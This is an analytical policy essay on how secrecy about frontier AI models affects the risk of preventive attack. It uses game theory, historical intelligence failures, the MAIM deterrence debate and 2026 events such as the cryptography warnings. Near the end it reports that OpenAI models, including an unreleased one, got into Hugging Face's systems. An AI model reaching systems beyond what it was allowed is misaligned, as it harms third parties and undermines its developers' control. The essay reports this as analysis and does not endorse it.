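The biggest difference from a secret bomb, which earns no money, is that AI investment can pay for itself. A company can build a better model to serve its customers or improve its own research, whatever that does to the balance of power. The investment cost *k* is then below zero, so the company invests even if it expects an attack, and visibility can't deter it. The rival knows the company is building and attacks whenever *D* is greater than *c*, whether or not it sees a sign.

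This assumes that the company keeps its profits after an attack. If sabotage would destroy them too, deterrence can work again, but only with a higher chance of detection. Suppose investing costs 0.1 and, if there is no attack, earns 0.2 from customers on top of the strategic gain of 0.4. The target then risks 0.1 for a possible 0.6, and the detection probability needed for peace rises from 75 to about 83 percent. Some uses of AI also don't pay commercially. A government that pays to have a model adapted for military planning has no sales to offset the cost, so it might hold back if it expected a rival to notice.

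The game also treats the target as a single state that weighs the risk of attack against the gain from arming. In the United States, a company decides whether to build an AI model, but the whole country would suffer from a conflict. A company that fears losing to its competitors, as Anthropic does, has little reason to stop just because a foreign government might feel threatened, so a foreign threat of attack can restrain it only if its own government steps in.

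Rivals already know that American companies are building stronger models, so secrecy mostly hides how strong those models are. This leaves a rival unsure about *D*, which can make an attack more or less likely. Suppose the rival would lose 0.2 by attacking and thinks a hidden model would shift power by either 0.1 or 0.9. If it gives the larger shift a 20 percent chance, the average shift is 0.26, which is more than it would lose by attacking, so it always attacks. With full information, it would attack only the one model in five that shifts power by 0.9. But if it gives the larger shift a 10 percent chance, the average is 0.18 and it never attacks, whereas with full information it would attack one model in ten.

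Secrecy therefore protects a country if its rival thinks the country's lead is fairly small. As the rival's estimate of that lead rises, secrecy puts the country at risk of attack whether its models are weak or strong. A rival that plans for the worst case would attack in both examples.

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect peace. An attack on a nuclear power could lead to a catastrophe whose harm would outweigh almost any gain from AI. If *c* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.4, the rival doesn't attack whatever the detection probability, so hiding a model adds no protection. Kocher was reassured about the United States and China for somewhat different reasons. China had already crossed the nuclear threshold in 1964, and the remaining large shift he could foresee, a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide, would take decades and be easy to see. The second reason doesn't apply well to AI, because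 a company can improve its software within months and with few outward signs. Nuclear deterrence would also be less reassuring if the rival thought AI could disable its nuclear forces, since *D* might then be greater than *c*.

Sabotage can bring back the risk of attack even between nuclear powers, because a rival might lose very little by launching a cyberattack on a data centre, especially if the victim can't prove who did it. With the values from the worked example and a detection probability of 0.5, the probability of an attack is zero when *c* is 0.5. If sabotage lowers *c* to 0.05, that probability rises to 56 percent, and 70 percent of the attacks hit a target that has not invested, because a rival with so little to lose needs very little suspicion to attack.

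Sabotage may not achieve much, however, because a company with a backup copy of its model could soon be working again. In the repeated game, the attacker compares the target's gain in each period with *c*/(*N* + 1). Suppose each period is a month, and the attacker would lose 0.6 from an open war that delays the target by 11 further months, or 0.04 from sabotage that delays it by one further month. The attacker would then lose 0.05 for each month of build-up prevented by war and 0.02 for each month prevented by sabotage. If the target would gain 0.03 a month, the attacker has reason to use sabotage but not to start a war. It would have to repeat the sabotage, though, and each attempt would give the target another chance to identify the attacker or retaliate.

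AI build-ups would also have to be very visible to reach the game's threshold for peace, which is a detection probability of 1 − *k*/*D*. If the strategic gain, *D*, is 20 times the cost of the investment, *k*, the rival must notice 95 percent of build-ups, and notice them in time to act. A satellite photograph of a data centre may give enough warning, but a report on automated AI research that arrives nine months late does not. Publishing a little more about internal models might therefore do little to lower the overall risk of attack, though it could still protect a country whose AI is less advanced than its rival fears.

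Peace cannot be certain when there are false alarms. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a sign always means that the target has invested, but a real sign, such as a new data centre or a burst of hiring, may appear without any such investment. If the target never invested, the deterrer would ignore every sign as false, and the target could then invest safely. So both states become somewhat unpredictable again, with the target sometimes investing and the deterrer sometimes attacking. In the worked example, a detection probability of 0.9 gives complete peace if there are no false alarms. If there is also a false sign 5 percent of the time when the target has built nothing, the probability of an attack is about 8 percent, and half of the attacks are mistaken.

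Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, study a game with error-prone intelligence in which the suspected state can also open its facilities to inspectors. Less accurate intelligence makes the watching state more eager to attack. In some cases the suspected state builds no bomb and the watching state's spies correctly report this, but the suspected state refuses inspection and the watching state attacks anyway. An AI developer could refuse inspection for ordinary commercial reasons, because it would expose some of what the developer wants to keep from rivals, such as its training methods.

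Debs and Monteiro also assume that the deterrer knows a build-up is possible and understands the target's incentives. Without that assumption, hiding works much better. In the worked example, the deterrer attacks without a sign only if it thinks a hidden build-up is at least 50 percent likely. A rival that puts the chance at 10 percent would attack only if it saw a clear sign, no matter how little it could see. With Ultra, Britain had the advantage of an unsuspecting rival, but American AI companies have given up that advantage by announcing what their unreleased models can do.

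## How do rivals plan when they cannot see the frontier?

A government that suspects a rival of hiding a much better model can mistakenly ignore a model that exists or react to one that doesn't. If ignoring a real model would be disastrous and reacting would have little downside, the government has reason to react even when it thinks the model probably doesn't exist.

### When acting looks justified

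Let *L* now stand for what a country loses if the threat is real and it does nothing, and *C* for the cost of acting, which it wastes if there was no threat. If the threat has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting costs *C*, assuming that it works. So acting looks justified when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

The deterrer makes the same comparison in Debs and Monteiro's game. (If a country regrets the cost only when the threat turns out to be false, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *C*.)

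Suppose, with invented numbers, that a temporary American lead would cost a rival 50 and lasting American dominance would cost it 500.

| Response | Cost | Threshold if the lead is temporary | Threshold if it means lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spying | 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Crash AI programme | 5 | 10% | 1% |
| Sabotage | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| Air strikes on data centres | 200 | Never justified | 40% |

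The two columns differ only in what the rival believes AI can do, since its evidence about the hidden model is the same in both. In the earlier example, an honest denial from well-informed American officials lowered Beijing's estimate from 30 to about 4 percent. That drop would rule out sabotage if Beijing expected a temporary lead, but not if it expected lasting dominance.

Worst-case planning goes further and ignores the probability. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to respond to even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were certain. Under the formula, a 1 percent chance justifies only responses that cost less than a hundredth of the loss. If leaders think the loss would be unlimited, their probability threshold for acting is zero, and only complete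 proof that there is no threat can reassure them.

The threshold rises again, to *C*/(*sL*), if an action prevents only a share *s* of the loss. For example, if sabotage prevents only a tenth of the loss that lasting dominance would cause, its threshold in the table rises from 2 to 20 percent.

Acting can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose a strike leads to nuclear war with probability *w*, and leaders consider nuclear war as bad as a rival's dominance. The expected loss from striking is then at least *wL*, so the threshold is at least *w*. A leader who sees a 40 percent chance of nuclear war should want to be more than 40 percent sure of the threat, however large *L* is. Fear of a rival's dominance can easily justify spying or a crash programme on thin evidence, but it can justify a strike on such evidence only if leaders also persuade themselves that the other side won't retaliate.

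### How large would the loss be?

Nobody has seen what a decisive lead in AI does to a rival, so *L* depends on what leaders believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance.

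An exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that these beliefs affect what people want to do. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith report that participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Role-play is weak evidence about real crises, but the result is what we would expect from the threshold.

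There are good reasons to think *L* is smaller than the enthusiasts say. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, questions whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. A rival with AGI might not be able to dominate a country that could still destroy its attacker after a first strike. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, which could prove unworkable.

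A Chinese planner can also read what American companies publish. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and that a lead of that size by 2028 would be enormously advantageous. The planner can conclude from this that losing would be damaging, without having to guess at Anthropic's secret models.

### Responses short of attack

Spying is the obvious first response because it is cheap and can show that a threat isn't there. Jacob Stokes of CNAS recommends that the United States also prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He acknowledges that for decades American intelligence has not organised itself to steal technical secrets.

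A crash programme is more expensive but useful whatever the rival has. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In one RAND model, a government deciding whether to accelerate weighs the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks, such as losing control of the AI. A government that believes a rival is secretly ahead will put more weight on speed. But the new programme looks to the rival like the start of a hidden build-up, and the rival may respond with one of its own.

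A country can use export controls to slow a rival without knowing what the rival has built. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Anthropic wants to stop Chinese developers from evading the controls and distilling American models. The controls may also make Chinese progress harder to judge, since smuggled chips don't appear in sales figures.

Governments can also relax safety rules, or not write any. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states may let companies proceed because they fear any intervention would spoil their chance of winning. This raises the risk of accidents later, even if it seems to have no downside at the time.

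Sabotage is the most aggressive response on the list. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. With payoffs invented for illustration, each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country is better off sabotaging whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

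The RAND paper then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated play, which in many games helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating later. But each side has to notice the cheating to punish it, and a hidden model or an unattributed cyberattack makes that difficult.

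### The missile gap

American intelligence badly overestimated Soviet missile forces in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype missiles operational by mid-1959. By August 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats attacked the Eisenhower administration over the "missile gap".

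The estimate for mid-1961 was still 50 to 100 launchers. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed enough of the country, analysts cut it to between 10 and 25, and a later count put the number at four.

The figure of 500 was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build if it tried, not a count of what anyone had seen it build. The Soviets' first intercontinental missile needed an enormous launch pad and hours of fuelling, so they deployed only a few and waited for a better one. Analysts couldn't see that decision because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and flights over it stopped when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

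Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In 1959 he boasted that a single factory was producing 250 missiles a year. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, which gave it a reason to believe him, and its intelligence staff gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones.

The United States responded by building missiles rather than attacking. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, all of them after its own analysts had concluded that the missile gap didn't exist. Other motives contributed to that number, but the deployment suggests that a crash programme can outlast the fear that helped start it.

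### The Soviet biological weapons programme

By contrast, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The US government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and raised the matter in 1980. But Western governments did not grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

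The error arose partly because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The treaty also had no inspectors. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so many officials saw no reason for Moscow to want them. In the terms used above, *L* looked small, and governments spend little on looking for threats they consider unimportant.

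Soviet scientists, meanwhile, overestimated American work on biological weapons. Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the United States kept a secret programme, which helped him justify his own work. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no such programme.

Frontier AI has features of both cases. OpenAI and Anthropic publish impressive results from models that nobody outside can use, and their data centres are easy to see. A foreign analyst who combines the two kinds of evidence is estimating what a country *could* have, which is how American analysts arrived at 500 missiles. Unlike Khrushchev's bluffs, the published results are real. Automated research inside a civilian company is more like Biopreparat, since it uses the same chips as ordinary products and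 needs no special building. Rivals will therefore probably overestimate developers that publicize their results and underestimate quiet ones, including a government adapting a model for its own use.

### Deterring a project that nobody can see

The most discussed plan for living with this uncertainty is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would fear both outcomes, and because data centres are vulnerable, they could respond with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its bid for dominance has less reason to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI superpowers are already in this position. They want states to make it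 safer, for instance by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

As a warning, they also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

The plan depends on rivals seeing a dangerous project in time. According to MIRI, Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs, which he expects to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". But such research is a purely internal use of AI, which outsiders see least. Outsiders learned how much of OpenAI's research its agents were doing only because the company published the figures.

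MIRI's main objection is that automated research grows gradually out of ordinary AI-assisted work, so there may be no clear moment when a company has moved from one to the other. A foreign government has to judge a company's progress from a distance, and even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also improve considerably after training.

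*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could threaten sabotage to make their rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it could detect only through those inspections.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would work. A developer can restart from a saved copy of its model. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly. By the formula, a low *s* should discourage sabotage. MIRI worries that a desperate government would instead attack targets whose loss would hurt more, including ones that have nothing to do with AI.

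MIRI's alternative is to draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both far better than they can see automated research. Such a rule would also delay a great deal of useful AI, as MIRI concedes.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They think most forecasts give rivals months or years to respond once AI research becomes fully automated. They also defend vague red lines by pointing out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger it, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

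However, they largely agree with their critics about visibility. They write that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs "plausibly would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation". Their example is Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. The comparison with the power grid doesn't remove this problem, because a government can't miss a nationwide blackout, but the state that made the threat may not know whether a rival's hidden model has crossed the line. Neither side can be sure what the other suspects.

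The defence analyst Michael Mazarr, whose work on deterrence MIRI used for its list of conditions, rejects threats of preventive war altogether. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

### RAND on preventive war

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried about war than either side of the MAIM debate. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that make preventive wars likely and applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

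They study the politics rather than the technology, so they focus on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not anyone can check it. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that if belief in powerful AI makes attack more likely, then explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself be dangerous. He didn't consider this a decisive reason to keep them uninformed.

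The finding about monopolies also suggests that the leading state might attack. A country that already has AGI may think it can win with less damage to itself, and it has a lead to protect. If a competitor keeps its best model secret, the leader has to guess whether that competitor is about to catch up. Secrecy in either the United States or China could therefore provoke an attack by the other.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a different approach from MAIM. They blame the all-out race on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whichever state reaches AGI first.

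In effect, they want to reduce *L*. In the table above, if a country could cut its loss from 500 to 50, its threshold for every response would be ten times higher and it would never find air strikes worthwhile. It could do this without knowing what its rival had hidden, so the strategy depends much less on intelligence than MAIM does. But nobody knows how to defend against weapons that don't exist yet, and leaders' fears wouldn't subside until they trusted the defences.

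### Talk of striking data centres

American analysts have worried about hidden Chinese progress for years. According to the South China Morning Post, CNAS warned in 2023 that China's lack of transparency could one day bring "strategic surprise" if the country made military AI breakthroughs in secret.

Stokes takes up that worry in a report of 27 August 2026. He accepts that the United States leads by some months but thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. He therefore asks Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that would train and run a Chinese AGI, including strikes before China has one. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such steps.

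The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was a typical headline. It is accurate but omits a good deal. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as noted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The corresponding recommendation in his summary is a scenario exercise on when and how to intervene. He also writes that AGI is not, and might never be, the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

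Stokes plans fairly carefully for the worst case, a secret Chinese sprint to AGI, although he doesn't think China's developers are mainly aiming for AGI. Asking in advance what evidence would justify an attack is sensible, since a government that waits for a crisis to ask may settle for whatever evidence it has. But he also warns that AGI may emerge in a way nobody can observe. If so, the intelligence he wants may never exist, and officials would have to decide on suspicion.

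Chinese commentators reacted to the threat and largely ignored the qualifications. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha, accused CNAS of pushing technological competition towards a hot war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, responded in Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the proposal to American anxiety. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese outlet SET News in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but his threat shows how large *C* could be.

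Criticism also came from the United States, where William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which reports his remarks in Chinese, concedes that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argues that public discussion of such strikes still poisons the atmosphere.

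These Chinese reactions are evidence of how Chinese commentators respond to a threat of attack. None of them concerns hidden American models, so they provide little evidence of what unreleased models Beijing thinks OpenAI or Anthropic has. Hendrycks and Khoja say that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. That is reasonable, but they cite no Chinese source for it.

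In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was attacking an enemy's infrastructure in wartime, not trying to stop a model, so the bombing is only weak evidence about preventive attack. It does make it harder to argue that no state would bomb a data centre.

### Do rivals react only to released products?

Perhaps governments don't plan for hidden models at all. Officials can test a released product and show it to a minister, but a hidden model is only a rumour to them, and many other things compete for their attention. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington despite earlier public warning signs. Even Stokes takes his estimate of the American lead from Epoch AI, which mostly has to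 compare models that outsiders can test.

A question from MIRI supports this view: if AI is so threatening, why have states not gone beyond export controls and sabotaged each other's projects, or threatened to? One answer is that they have sabotaged projects, and that successful sabotage looks like a failed training run. Another is that leaders still think *L* is modest or that sabotage achieves little, either of which would keep them below the threshold even if they took hidden models seriously. The apparent calm is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it seems.

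The chip controls of October 2022 are evidence that governments can act on a capability that doesn't exist yet, at least when acting requires little sacrifice. The United States imposed the controls several weeks before ChatGPT came out because of what China might do with advanced computing in future, not in response to an alarming Chinese chatbot.

Sputnik suggests how both accounts could be partly right. American officials had known for years that the Soviet Union was working on long-range missiles, but the satellite made the public and Congress take the danger seriously, and they then imagined that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles. A government may likewise discount hidden AI for a long time, until some visible event startles it into assuming the worst. An AI model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough, even if no foreigner had ever used the model.

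## What happens when a hidden capability suddenly becomes known?

How a rival reacts to a hidden capability depends partly on how it finds out. The owner may announce the capability, an insider or journalist may expose it, an accident may reveal it, or the rival may discover it by spying. How the capability becomes known determines who controls the timing and affects what people conclude about anything still hidden.

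| Route | Who controls the timing | What the audience may conclude about the rest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner announces it | The owner | It has something better in reserve, or it is exaggerating | GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" cyber rating, September 2026 |
| An insider or journalist exposes it | The source and the publisher | Officials are probably hiding more | Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, 2002 |
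| An accident shows it | Nobody | The owner may not know what else its models can do | The Hugging Face breach, July 2026 |
| A rival discovers it | The rival, which can wait for years | The rival's spies may have missed other projects | Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, 2009 |

A rival that discovers a hidden project can estimate how many others it has missed. If its spies detect each project with probability *d*, then after *k* discoveries it should expect about *k*(1 − *d*)/*d* undetected projects. A rival that detects one project in four should suspect three more for each one it finds, while a rival that detects four in five should suspect only one more for every four it finds. The same discovery is therefore more alarming to a badly informed rival. The calculation doesn't work when the owner announces a project, because the owner chose what to reveal.

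### The cryptography warnings of 2026

The main recent case began on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. HAWK belongs to post-quantum cryptography, a group of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a comment that Willison (2026) posted the next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing of AI's progress in this area could hardly have been better, because the world was already replacing its older methods.

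The private warnings that summer were more serious. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The administration asked the companies to pause this research, though accounts differ on when. *美国安局拟限制AI密码学研究* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic's research had been paused since October and Google's since November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that dates the request to only weeks before December. The NSA may have approached the companies at different times. The agency also wanted them to leave any further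 work to a small team that would coordinate with it.

In November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, warned staff not to use internal AI systems without permission on mathematical problems that might help break encryption, according to a Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *AI突破令现有加密标准面临更早威胁，NSA与科技巨头紧急呼吁升级* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic published another attack, which unreleased Claude models had found. It targets the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the attack would need far more computing than existing ones, which are already impractical.

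Then, on 2 December, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement with two other agencies, reported by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, it added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA named no companies or algorithms. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

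The warning frightened people but was too vague to tell them what was wrong. It was unclear whether the NSA meant the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the Financial Times' sources said the discoveries had not broken RSA-2048, the main version used on the internet. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by almost 14 percent at one point on 3 December.

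That day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The New York Times published its story about the pause the same day.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. They said that while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, and both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the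 first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding how they found the weaknesses and the exact dates. Bitcoin recovered some of its losses after the statement.

### How long the secret lasted

If the first private warnings came between late June and late September, the companies and the government kept the matter from the public for ten weeks to five and a half months. The weaknesses may be more recent than the first warnings, but outsiders can't check because the companies are withholding the dates.

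Within three days of the NSA's hint, by 5 December, the public knew who had made the discoveries, that unreleased models had played a part, and that the NSA had reportedly asked for a pause. The public still did not know which algorithms had the weaknesses or how the attacks worked. The participants had hidden the problem for months, but after the hint they could protect only the technical details.

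This is a poor test of how long a determined owner could keep such a secret. The companies and the NSA wanted organisations to replace vulnerable systems, which would have been hard to arrange without explaining why. A government that mainly wanted to read foreign messages would have said nothing. But more and more people were learning the secret. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Oracle had all received briefings, and rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were already spreading online.

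The episode also made earlier assurances look less complete. On 30 November Anthropic had written that its new results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". That was true of those results, but the company had already warned officials about weaknesses in systems in use, and two days later the NSA revealed that such weaknesses existed. Readers who had taken Anthropic's statement as a general reassurance had reason to interpret its next one more narrowly. Sabin had already inferred from the NSA's warning that there might be further unpublished breakthroughs, and the joint statement confirmed that there were.

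### What other governments did

The allied governments that responded mostly told organisations to hurry. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the advances could seriously threaten encryption, but saw no imminent danger, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The NCSC, which had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. The European Commission shared the American concern, and German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines, according to Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026).

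China's reaction is harder to judge. On 3 December, the state news agency 新华社 reported the American warning in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026). A day later, Reuters reported that Chinese models had helped find weaknesses in encryption, in work that began before the NSA's warning. According to AsiaOne's reprint of the Reuters story, *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers at universities in Finland and China had compiled 556 security findings on China's 119 proposed new standards. They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 of these, 25 of them critical, and a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai contributed to 56 of the 63. Neither article is an official Chinese response.

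The findings about China's proposals show that Chinese models are already doing this kind of work. But the findings concern experimental designs, so they don't establish that Chinese developers could repeat the American discoveries. The NSA has now confirmed that AI companies found weaknesses in systems currently in use, though it hasn't said what they are. This gives researchers elsewhere a much better reason to look for them.

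A suspicious official in Beijing could draw worse conclusions than the allies did. The NSA, whose job includes reading foreign communications, knew about the companies' progress for months before it warned anybody publicly. Whitehouse said he expected exploitation of the weakness to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, which would do little to reassure a foreign intelligence target. The NSA also wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, and Beijing can assume that the Americans do the same.

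Even so, an attack would have achieved little. Researchers would still know about a mathematical weakness after a data centre was bombed, and China could protect its future messages by changing its ciphers. The news therefore gave China a strong reason to improve its defences and almost no reason to attack, at least over the weaknesses themselves.

### Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach

Anthropic was more open about Claude Mythos Preview, though news of it leaked first. In late March 2026, Fortune reported on a draft blog post about the model that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic announced the model in April and described its cyber capabilities, but gave access only to selected partners. Britain's AI Security Institute tested those capabilities and published its evaluation that month, but China had no access to the model.

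Chinese officials were worried, although the strongest public reaction took months. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasted China's public support for open AI with its private fear of a closed American model it could not use. The following month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. But Chen wrote of capabilities that "some countries and organizations possess", so he evidently saw a company's product as part of a national threat.

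China refused to slow its AI development, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, which also covered Chen's essay. There is no public sign that the announcement of Mythos led China to attack or sabotage Anthropic, though successful sabotage might well stay secret.

An owner's announcement can also sound like advertising. When OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described their problem as convincing investors that business was growing while assuring governments that the models were safe. A foreign analyst could reasonably wonder whether a warning was meant for investors or governments. Chen's essay suggests that Beijing took at least some of the claims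 seriously.

OpenAI had no such control over the breach in July, when its models, including an unreleased one, got into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August the company acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This and other AI-related breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs, according to the same article.

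When an accident reveals a hidden capability, outsiders also learn that the developer failed to control the model. An announcement at least implies that the developer has tested the model and understands some of what it can do. The Hugging Face breach showed that a developer had not understood what its model could do, so outsiders had reason to suspect that other internal models also had abilities their developers had not noticed.

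If the victim were a foreign ministry, as in the earlier example, it would have to decide whether the breach was an accident or an attack before it heard any explanation. OpenAI's report came at least three and a half weeks after the breach, and a government that thought it was under attack might not wait that long.

### Natanz and Fordow

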